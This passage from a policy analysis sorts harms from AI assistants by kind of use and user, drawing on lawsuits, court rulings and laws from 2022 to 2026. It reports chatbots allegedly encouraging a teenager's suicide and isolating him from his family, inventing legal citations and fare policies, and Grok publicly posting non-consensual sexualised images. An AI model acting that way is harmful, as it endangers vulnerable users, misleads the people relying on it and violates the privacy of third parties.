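The posts describe several harms that databases seldom record. One subcategory covers addiction, dependency and over-reliance, and another, with about 8,500 posts, covers grief when a provider withdraws or changes an AI companion. Posts about this grief surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Some users wrote about the model as they might about a dead friend. A database would be unlikely to record the retirement as an incident, because retiring a product is an ordinary business decision,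 but the distress suggests how much some people had come to rely on the model.

Workers also complained that managers forced AI on them before it was ready and left them to correct its output. One person described a junior colleague who pasted more than 200 customer records, including phone numbers and purchase histories, into an online chatbot while fixing a database query. This is misuse by a business, but nobody outside the firm would normally hear of it unless the records leaked.

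The number of posts is less reliable than it looks. The most common category, at 45%, was user frustration, much of it about routine faults. When the researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected, only 70% concerned harm from AI, which suggests a true total nearer 400,000. They also checked 50 posts the model had rejected and found one it should have kept. At that rate, it would have missed roughly 100,000 of the 5.1 million posts it rejected, though a single post is a very weak basis for an estimate.

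Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, which skews the sample. Nobody verified their stories, and some posts describe fears rather than events. Rowe and colleagues compared their taxonomy with MIT's 24 types of risk and found that it fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including environmental harm and the concentration of power. People rarely trace such large-scale harms to a particular product. None of the taxonomy's 47 subcategories deals specifically with the loss of skills, probably because people can't complain about a loss they haven't noticed. The posts are therefore most useful as an early warning of harms that people feel, such as dependence and grief.

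### Coverage of the nine categories

None of these studies counts incidents by both kind of use and kind of user. Li and colleagues distinguish individuals from organisations among the users who suffer harm, but not among those who cause it. The table below is therefore a judgement of how well the databases cover each category, based on which incidents they accept and who reports to them.

| | Individual | Business | Government |
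|---|---|---|---|
| **Overuse** | Rare, unless dependence leads to a public crisis | Almost absent | Almost absent |
| **Misuse** | Rare, because few people publicise their own mistakes | Some, especially when courts expose it | Some, when an appeal or a journalist exposes it |
| **Abuse** | Probably the most common, though many culprits are unknown | Some, such as websites full of mass-produced articles | Some propaganda, but little secret surveillance |

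The databases cover abuse best when it has a visible victim. They cover abuse by governments less well, because people under secret surveillance do not know to report it. They record misuse mainly when someone, such as a judge, can demand an explanation. A firm that loses a client over an unchecked report can usually keep the reason private.

Researchers could replace part of this judgement with counts fairly easily. For each incident, the dataset that Allmendinger and colleagues released records whether the use fitted the system's intended purpose and who was responsible: a listed company, a private AI company, another company, a public body, a person or nobody identifiable. Researchers would still have to separate careless uses from deliberate ones, and assistants from other AI. This would give a rough count for the six categories of misuse and abuse, but the overuse row would stay nearly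 empty because those cases were never reported.

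## Cases involving courts, businesses and public bodies

A well-documented case can include details that a database entry usually leaves out, such as whether the user knew the assistant was wrong. Useful questions to ask of each case are what the assistant did, what the user failed to do or meant to do, who was harmed, what remedy followed, and where the case belongs in the grid.

The complaint that opens a lawsuit contains one side's allegations. A finding is what a court or official inquiry concludes after weighing the evidence. A settlement usually ends a lawsuit without any findings.

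### Deaths after long conversations with a chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to Tech Justice Law's press release *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, adds in its *Litigation Case Study* that he first used ChatGPT for homework and that it later discouraged him from confiding in his family.

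OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since an assistant can recommend a helpline in one reply and do harm in the next. The chat history records what ChatGPT wrote but can't establish whether he would have lived if he hadn't used it.

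In February 2026 a California judge grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until one judge could take them over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order settles none of the allegations. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

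*Garcia v. Character Technologies* began earlier and got further. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the claims would then succeed, so the ruling did not test the allegations themselves.

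The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case is good evidence that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but no court found that the chatbot caused the death.

Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI's defence in the Raine case referred to "misuse" of ChatGPT. That word shifts responsibility towards the user in court, but not in the grid. If the parents' allegations are true, a boy in crisis relied on an assistant that was unfit to help him, so his death belongs under misuse by an individual. His growing isolation from his family would be overuse, because it built up over months of conversations.

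The plaintiffs in the grouped cases also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that foster dependence, for example by having it remember intimate details and mirror users' emotions. If the company knowingly kept a harmful design for profit, the cases would also involve abuse by a business, as in the earlier example of a companion app. Proving this would probably require internal documents, which can become public in a trial but usually stay private after a settlement.

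### Invented citations in court

By 23 November 2026, Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases with material that AI had made up (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, not if an opponent merely alleged it.

Lawyers are a minority of the people involved, although they get most of the publicity. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Most of the American cases are therefore misuse by individuals, many of whom could not easily have paid for a lawyer. The lawyers' cases are mostly misuse by businesses.

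*LNU v. Blanche*, a June 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows how invented cases can get past an entire law firm. The case involved briefs that a California immigration firm had filed for three asylum seekers. Law graduates without licences wrote the firm's legal arguments. The firm said it prohibited AI, but its lawyers admitted that they did not normally check the graduates' citations. The opening brief cited two cases that don't exist, and the lawyers eventually conceded that a brief writer had probably used AI.

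The court disciplined two lawyers for what they signed, filed and later said about the errors, and said that using AI was not itself an offence. A lawyer who files an invented case breaks the same rules whether a person or a machine invented it. The court's reasoning closely matches the grid's definition of misuse, which also depends on a failure to check the output. The court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months and ordered each to pay a $2,500 penalty. Their clients won the appeal despite the errors.

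The penalties were severe because the lawyers had blamed typing errors, and one had repeatedly denied in court that anyone had used AI. The judges inferred that both lawyers had knowingly misled them. Lying about an assistant afterwards does not change the category of the original misuse, because the lie is not itself a use of the assistant.

The lawyers' later conduct in *Mata v. Avianca* is harder to classify than their original filing, which was misuse. When the airline and the court questioned the invented cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance", which means deliberately not finding out the truth. Someone who avoids learning whether a document is fake, and then gives it to a judge who has asked exactly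 that, comes close to knowing deception, which would be abuse.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees between a lawyer and a city in Mississippi, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The city's filings count as misuse by a government if its lawyers were on its staff, or by a business if they came from an outside firm.

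New cases have become less frequent during 2026, which Charlotin mostly attributes to better AI. But the Ninth Circuit warns that a subtler error, citing a real case for a point it doesn't support, may be more dangerous. Searching for an invented case's name exposes it immediately, but someone has to read a real case to find that it has been misdescribed. The court cites tests from 2024 in which two research tools built for lawyers gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of questions. Today's tools are probably better, but a fall in invented cases doesn't show that lawyers are checking more carefully.

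### A company's liability for its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount, but did not get it.

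In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims body in British Columbia treated this as negligent misrepresentation. The customer had to prove five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The customer lost money as a result.

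Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ruled that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

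The Air Canada case is an example of misuse by a business. The company did not take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot's answers were accurate, though nobody there meant to mislead a grieving passenger. The passenger is a third party because the airline chose the chatbot.

Air Canada's chatbot may not have been generative, although people often cite the ruling as the first on liability for generative AI. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, which makes this uncertainty less important.

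The ruling also has modest legal weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Sookman (2024) sees it as a small extension of existing law on automated tools.

The tribunal left open whether a well-written disclaimer would protect a company, because Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never produced them. The tribunal also required only reasonable care, so a company that tested its assistant thoroughly might escape liability for a very rare false answer, and the customer would then bear the loss. As assistants improve, more of the remaining errors may be of this kind.

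### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Fortune (2025) reported.

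The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, according to Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. The invented sources make that claim harder to believe, even if it is true, because readers can no longer assume that the authors based their conclusions on evidence they had read.

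CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22%, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The case is most obviously misuse by a business, with the department and the taxpayers who fund it as third parties. No evidence has emerged that a jobseeker lost money because of the errors.

It is less clear whether the department also misused AI. It had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account, so it knew that AI was available. It also published the report without noticing the false references. If officials knew that Deloitte was using the tool and asked for no extra checks, the government was responsible for some misuse too. If they didn't know, their mistake was trusting a consultant, which isn't a use of an assistant.

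### Choosing which veterans' contracts to cancel

In June 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica described a tool for finding contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the tool's code, was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) with no background in health care or government. The code sent the text of contracts to a language model, which labelled each contract as essential or "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it.

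ProPublica obtained the code and found serious faults. The code gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model also got prices wrong, valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those valuations would total more than $34 billion, an error that a comparison with payment records should have exposed quickly.

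The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them that the department had since cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. A contract's presence on the list doesn't prove that the tool caused its cancellation, because officials might have cancelled it anyway. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend simply acting on his code's output.

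The case belongs under misuse by a government if officials relied on the labels without reading the contracts. The tool was unfit to decide alone, since a model given part of a contract and no information about the hospital can hardly judge whether the hospital needs the service. If staff properly reviewed every label, the tool may have done little more than waste their time. An outsider would need the reviewers' notes to know which happened, and a supplier whose contract was cancelled is unlikely to see them.

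Cutting spending is a lawful aim, so wanting to cancel contracts doesn't make this abuse. It would be abuse if officials knew the labels were wrong and used them to hide an unlawful reason for their decisions. ProPublica's findings concern carelessness and don't show that officials did this.

### A football match that never happened

In autumn 2025, officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban in a report to the local Safety Advisory Group. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

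The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Members of Parliament that the police "do not use AI" and that the error came from a Google search. PC Gamer reports that he later wrote to correct this, saying he had just learned that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. His admission is unusually strong evidence of what the assistant did because it was against his own interest.

Copilot's effect on the ban is much less certain. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, states that false information from Copilot "led to" the ban. But according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, the police inspectorate found that the recommendation was influenced by confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new information as support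 for what one already believes.

The force also made errors that did not involve Copilot. Firstpost reports that an assistant chief constable told MPs that Jewish representatives had backed the ban, a claim the force later withdrew. If the police would have recommended the ban anyway, the invented match contributed little to the supporters' exclusion. Its clearer harm was putting false evidence before a public body.

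The classification depends on what the police knew:

- If an officer believed the match was real and didn't look it up, this was misuse by a government.
- If officers wanted the ban so much that they didn't examine convenient evidence, it was still misuse, though a worse case of it.
- If someone knew the match was fictional and left it in the report, it was abuse.

Guildford said his belief was honest and he had not intended to mislead anyone. The finding of confirmation bias also suggests carelessness more than deceit, so the case is best classified as misuse unless new evidence emerges. It is still close to abuse, because a biased official has less reason to check a falsehood that suits them.

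Guildford retired early. His temporary successor, Scott Green, accepted the inspectorate's findings, suspended Copilot and referred the force to the police conduct watchdog, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. GB News' *Police STILL working with AI tool used to support Maccabi fan ban* reports that more than 20 other forces were still using Copilot. Suspending Copilot removes one source of invented facts but doesn't make officers check the other claims in an intelligence report.

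In another English case, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim personal statement, which tells a court how a crime has affected someone. The officer's surviving instructions show that they wanted the highest sentence and a statement that would make the judge weep, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Appeal judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but left the offender's four-year sentence in place. The force took the officer off frontline duty.

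This looks more like abuse than the football report does, because the officer wanted to influence a judge with emotional language that the mother had not written. But even the exact prompt leaves some doubt about whether the officer intended to deceive, because the officer may have thought of Copilot as help with wording and expected the mother to correct the draft.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

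xAI built its assistant, Grok, into its social network, X. Around the end of 2025, people discovered that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini or less. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly beneath the original.

Using a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. It estimated that roughly 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The total includes images of invented people as well as edited photographs of real ones, so it doesn't give the number of victims.

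On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that it would stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later.

One image can involve harm from two users, because xAI was running Grok on its own network as well as supplying it. The facts about each of them need separate treatment:

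| User | Conduct | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A person on X | Has Grok undress a stranger to humiliate them | Abuse by an individual |
| xAI, before it knew what was happening | Lets Grok edit and publish photographs without adequate safeguards | Misuse by a business |
| xAI, after it knew | Keeps the feature running while it works on a fix | Misuse by a business |
| xAI, after it knew | Keeps the feature running because the images attract customers | Abuse by a business |

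The last two rows could look identical from outside. After the company restricted the feature to subscribers, fewer people could make the images, but those who still could were paying customers. This is a reason to investigate the company's motives, but it doesn't prove what they were. As with the benefits office that kept a faulty system, the evidence is probably in internal messages.

This case is recorded in both categories because the people who typed the requests and the company were both responsible. Programs for undressing photographs existed long before Grok, but a person had to find one, use it and then post the picture. The company's choices allowed Grok to combine these steps in a single public reply, on a site where the victim's friends and colleagues might see it. The users were also responsible, since many other people had the same tool and didn't use it this way.

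### What a case can prove

One well-established case proves that a harm can happen. The football report shows that a police force can fail to notice an invented match before using it as evidence. Cases also show how the harm happened, including which check was missing. Someone could have looked up the fixture in a minute or two, and reading the cases cited in the asylum seekers' brief would have exposed its errors.

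The evidence is stronger for some cases than for others. The evidence for the police error is an admission, and for the asylum brief it is a court's findings, but the Raine complaint is still only one side's account. Even undisputed facts may not show what would have happened without the assistant. This is the main uncertainty about the deaths, the football ban and the veterans' contracts.

Collections of cases like these cannot show how often a harm happens, because nobody knows what share of cases is noticed. Charlotin's 2,334 cases imply about 4,700 filings with AI-invented material if courts notice half of such filings, and about 117,000 if they notice one in 50.

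The asylum case suggests that errors can easily go unnoticed. The government's lawyers did not mention the invented cases in their reply, and both sides asked the court to decide without a hearing. The court refused, and one of the asylum seekers' lawyers then found the errors while preparing for the hearing.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, calculates about one documented case of AI hallucination for every 41,000 American lawsuits since January 2023. Clio acknowledges that this misses the errors nobody caught. The rate is also a poor measure of the risk when someone uses AI, because the total includes lawsuits in which nobody used it.

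Like incident databases, court cases miss slow harms such as deskilling. A lawsuit requires an organisation to sue and a loss that a court can recognise. None of these cases involves overuse by a business or a government.

Courts could measure how often briefs cite invented cases instead of waiting for complaints. A clerk could draw 1,000 recent briefs at random and look up every case they cite. If no brief cited an invented case, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, and if 20 did, it would probably be between about 1% and 3%. Checking whether each real case supports the argument would take much longer, but a smaller sample would show whether that subtler error is now more common than invented cases.

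## Which of these harms laws and company policies cover

Courts dealt with the invented citations and with Air Canada's chatbot under rules much older than AI. Lawmakers have also begun to write laws specifically for AI. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Together, these old and new laws cover abuse much better than overuse, and they restrict companies more than security services.

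### Fake images and manipulation

Fraud, blackmail and hacking are crimes whether or not the criminal uses an assistant, so the main difficulty is catching the culprit. Laws used to cover fake sexual images less well. Nearly all American states now prohibit them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of the victim's request. The Act doesn't apply to someone who makes an image but keeps it private.

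The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It covers systems built for this purpose and any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images because its provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

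The second part seems to fit Grok, which xAI didn't sell as an undressing tool. But the ban applies only to images that show intimate parts or sexual acts, and the law's preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Editing a photo to put a stranger in a bikini, the request that began the Grok episode, would not break this rule, although it may break others. The amended Act also still puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so victims of a private individual have to rely on national criminal law.

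The Act's ban on manipulation is the part most relevant to businesses. An AI system may not use purposefully deceptive techniques, or exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts the person's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Chinese studio that passed off AI personas as people would probably break this rule if it had customers in Europe. A companion app that delays users from leaving by hinting that it has one more thing to say probably wouldn't, unless a regulator could show that such small delays add up to significant harm.

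Political fakes are harder to ban. More than half of US states have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign material, but federal courts have blocked those in Hawaii and California because the laws could deter parody and satire.

### Laws against catastrophes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

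These laws apply to providers, not users, and focus on very large harms. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If fraudsters used cloned voices to take $10,000 from each of 200,000 families, the losses would total $2 billion, but each incident would fall far below the threshold.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that rules for general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The same model can write children's stories, legal documents and software, and each use has its own dangers. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size, which are poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regulating uses and their effects.

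Their argument is persuasive for a benefits office, because the danger comes from how the office decides claims. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a terrorist will ignore any rule about use, while a developer can test a model and block dangerous answers before release. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss placing responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. That is probably the provider in the case of a weapon, but it is the office when a benefit is wrongly refused, because its staff could have checked the claimant's file.

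### Careless use at work and in government

The EU AI Act's main protection against careless use applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for decisions about jobs, education, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a deployer of such a system must do:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
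- monitor the system, and suspend it if it seems to present a risk
- keep its logs for at least six months
- tell people when it helps to make a decision about them.

These duties might apply to the benefits office where a clerk refused a claim based on an AI summary, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. If they did, the office would have to tell the man with the back injury that AI was used in the decision, which would give him a reason to ask what the summary left out. The office would also have to appoint a competent overseer, but it could do so and still let clerks refuse claims without opening the files.

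But the duties may not apply, because the provider sells the assistant for general use and the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The office could argue that summarising a file is such a task, even though the absence of the surgeon's report may have decided the case.

The duties have also not taken effect yet. The EU moved the deadline for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Cooley gives a deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The original Act set that date for systems already on the market, so the duties may apply last to public offices that keep their old software.

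The EU has also weakened a broader duty. The original Article 4 required every provider and deployer to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The preamble cites the burden on smaller firms as one reason. A firm could probably comply by running a short course, and staff who have learned that assistants make things up may still not check an assistant's output when they are busy.

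American federal agencies have separate rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office ordered them, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, and give people a way to appeal. National security systems are exempt. AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An agency could therefore avoid the rules by insisting that its staff made the decision. Outsiders couldn't determine whether staff had made the decisions about the veterans' contracts.

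Hardly any AI laws cover careless use by individuals. A patient who changes a dose after one unchecked chatbot answer breaks no rule, and few people would want to punish the patient. Since August 2026 the EU has required new chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but most people who ask ChatGPT about a medicine already know this and still need a way to tell whether the answer is right.

### Time limits for children

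The clearest rules on overuse concern children and companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243 as the first enacted law on companion chatbots with protections tailored to minors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could well meet the definition, since people form lasting attachments to it.

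SB 243 requires the operator to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, whatever the user's age. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. A 13-year-old who has claimed to be 18 may never see the reminders, because they are required only when the operator knows the user is a minor. Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

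In September 2026 California went further with SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine. By default, chatbots will have to limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Parents can change these limits. Operators must also undergo independent audits and take measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support.

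A teenager who talks to an AI companion for two and a half hours every evening would get no reminder under SB 243, but SB 1119 would interrupt the conversation after an hour. Even two hours a day adds up to 730 hours a year. Time is also a poor measure of lost learning. A pupil who copies homework answers for 15 minutes a day is well within the limit but may learn less than one who spends an hour asking for hints.

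China's interim measures on human-like AI services include mental health risk assessments, time quotas and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe China as the only country to have legislated directly on AI addiction, although they find the scope of the measures unclear. Their claim about China was already slightly too strong when they wrote it, because SB 243, which includes break reminders, dates from October 2025. SB 1119 has since made the claim out of date.

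They also argue that the EU AI Act doesn't cover addiction because it bans only intentional subliminal influence, but the Act also bans exploiting vulnerable people through a system with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting their behaviour. A regulator could try to use this ban against an app that exploits lonely teenagers. The regulator would have to show significant harm, but not that the company meant to make them dependent.

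These laws barely address deskilling, and none requires employers to keep their staff in practice. The EU Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but not the gradual loss of an ability. One model is aviation, where the American regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

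### Police and security services

The EU AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on their profile or personality. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for purposes listed in the Act, such as finding a missing person, and they normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first.

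The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by a private contractor. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security. Suppose a police unit has an assistant compile files on climate protesters. The Act applies if the purpose is to prevent blocked roads, but a government that describes the protesters as a threat to the state will argue that the work is exempt. Constitutions and human rights law still apply, but protesters can hardly challenge a file they don't know exists.

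American law is patchier. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Massachusetts is one of the few states to restrict police use of facial recognition, while some cities have banned their own agencies from using it. These rules cover only facial recognition, so they wouldn't stop an officer from using an assistant to sort through years of lawfully collected messages.

### Usage policies and the Pentagon dispute

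A usage policy is the part of a provider's contract that sets out what customers may not do with an assistant. It can cover people and conduct that the law doesn't. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for example, barred fraud, weapons development, and personalised legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. It also required human review of high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and essential government services, so on paper it covered the benefits clerk years before the EU's rules will.

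In practice, providers enforce such policies mainly against abuse, because a classifier can flag a request for malicious software but can't detect whether a clerk opened a file afterwards. The provider also writes the rules, decides who has broken them and can change them at any time. A customer running an open model on its own computers can ignore them, as the consultant behind the surveillance system in Mali could after Anthropic banned the account.

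Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a government refuses a provider's limits. The company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security danger. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

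The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Enforcing a usage policy requires some control over how customers use a model. If that control counts against a supplier, the military will find providers less acceptable when they can enforce limits on its use of their models.

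The government has a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a company, should decide how to defend the country. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a supplier that could withdraw a tool during a war would be dangerous. But this argument depends on the law already setting adequate limits. Curl and Rozenshtein call the dispute a flashpoint in the debate over AI surveillance, where American law has many gaps. A usage policy is a weak substitute for a law because it binds only one company's customers, and a government can look for a supplier that imposes fewer restrictions.

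### The main rule in each category

The table below is a judgement about which rule matters most in each category, based mainly on American and EU law.

| Category | Main rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse by individuals | California's SB 243 and SB 1119; China's interim measures | Operators of companion chatbots | Most dependence among adults; loss of skill |
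| Overuse by businesses | EU duty to support AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Any duty to keep staff in practice |
| Overuse by governments | EU duty to support AI literacy | Public bodies that use AI | Any duty to be able to work without AI |
| Misuse by individuals | Providers' usage policies | Customers, through a contract | Checks that happen outside the chat |
| Misuse by businesses | Negligence law and professional rules; EU oversight duties from December 2027 | Companies and professionals | Errors that nobody notices; many everyday uses |
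| Misuse by governments | EU oversight duties; US memorandum M-25-21 | Public bodies | National security; uses that an agency calls minor |
| Abuse by individuals | Criminal law, including the Take It Down Act | Culprits, and platforms that host images | Culprits whom nobody can identify or reach |
| Abuse by businesses | EU ban on manipulation; consumer law | Providers and deployers | Small harms that add up |
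| Abuse by governments | EU limits on surveillance; constitutional and human rights law | Police and other public bodies | National security uses; states that ignore the rules |

Laws and company policies are weakest on overuse by organisations and abuse by governments. Lawmakers have barely considered overuse by organisations, and they have deliberately exempted much of the abuse by governments.

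### Why overuse gets so little attention

Chalkidis and Søgaard measured how much developers and researchers neglect overuse. They collected technical reports and similar documents that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek published about their models between 2022 and 2025. They searched these for keywords on 14 topics, from hate speech to addiction, and checked by hand that each document used the keyword in the relevant sense. They counted a topic as considered if a document discussed it, reported a test for it or mentioned an intention to reduce it.

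Even by that generous standard, the companies gave little attention to deskilling and addiction. They had considered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and over the last two years they had given more attention to hacking and to chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

The pattern was similar in research. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the proceedings of the leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Of the roughly 18,000 papers from 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, and ten of those, about one in 200, were on thinking and mental health. They found none on deskilling and two on addiction, one of which proposed suggesting breaks to users to keep them engaged in the long term.

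Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations:

1. Companies work first on what the law already requires, such as avoiding discrimination.
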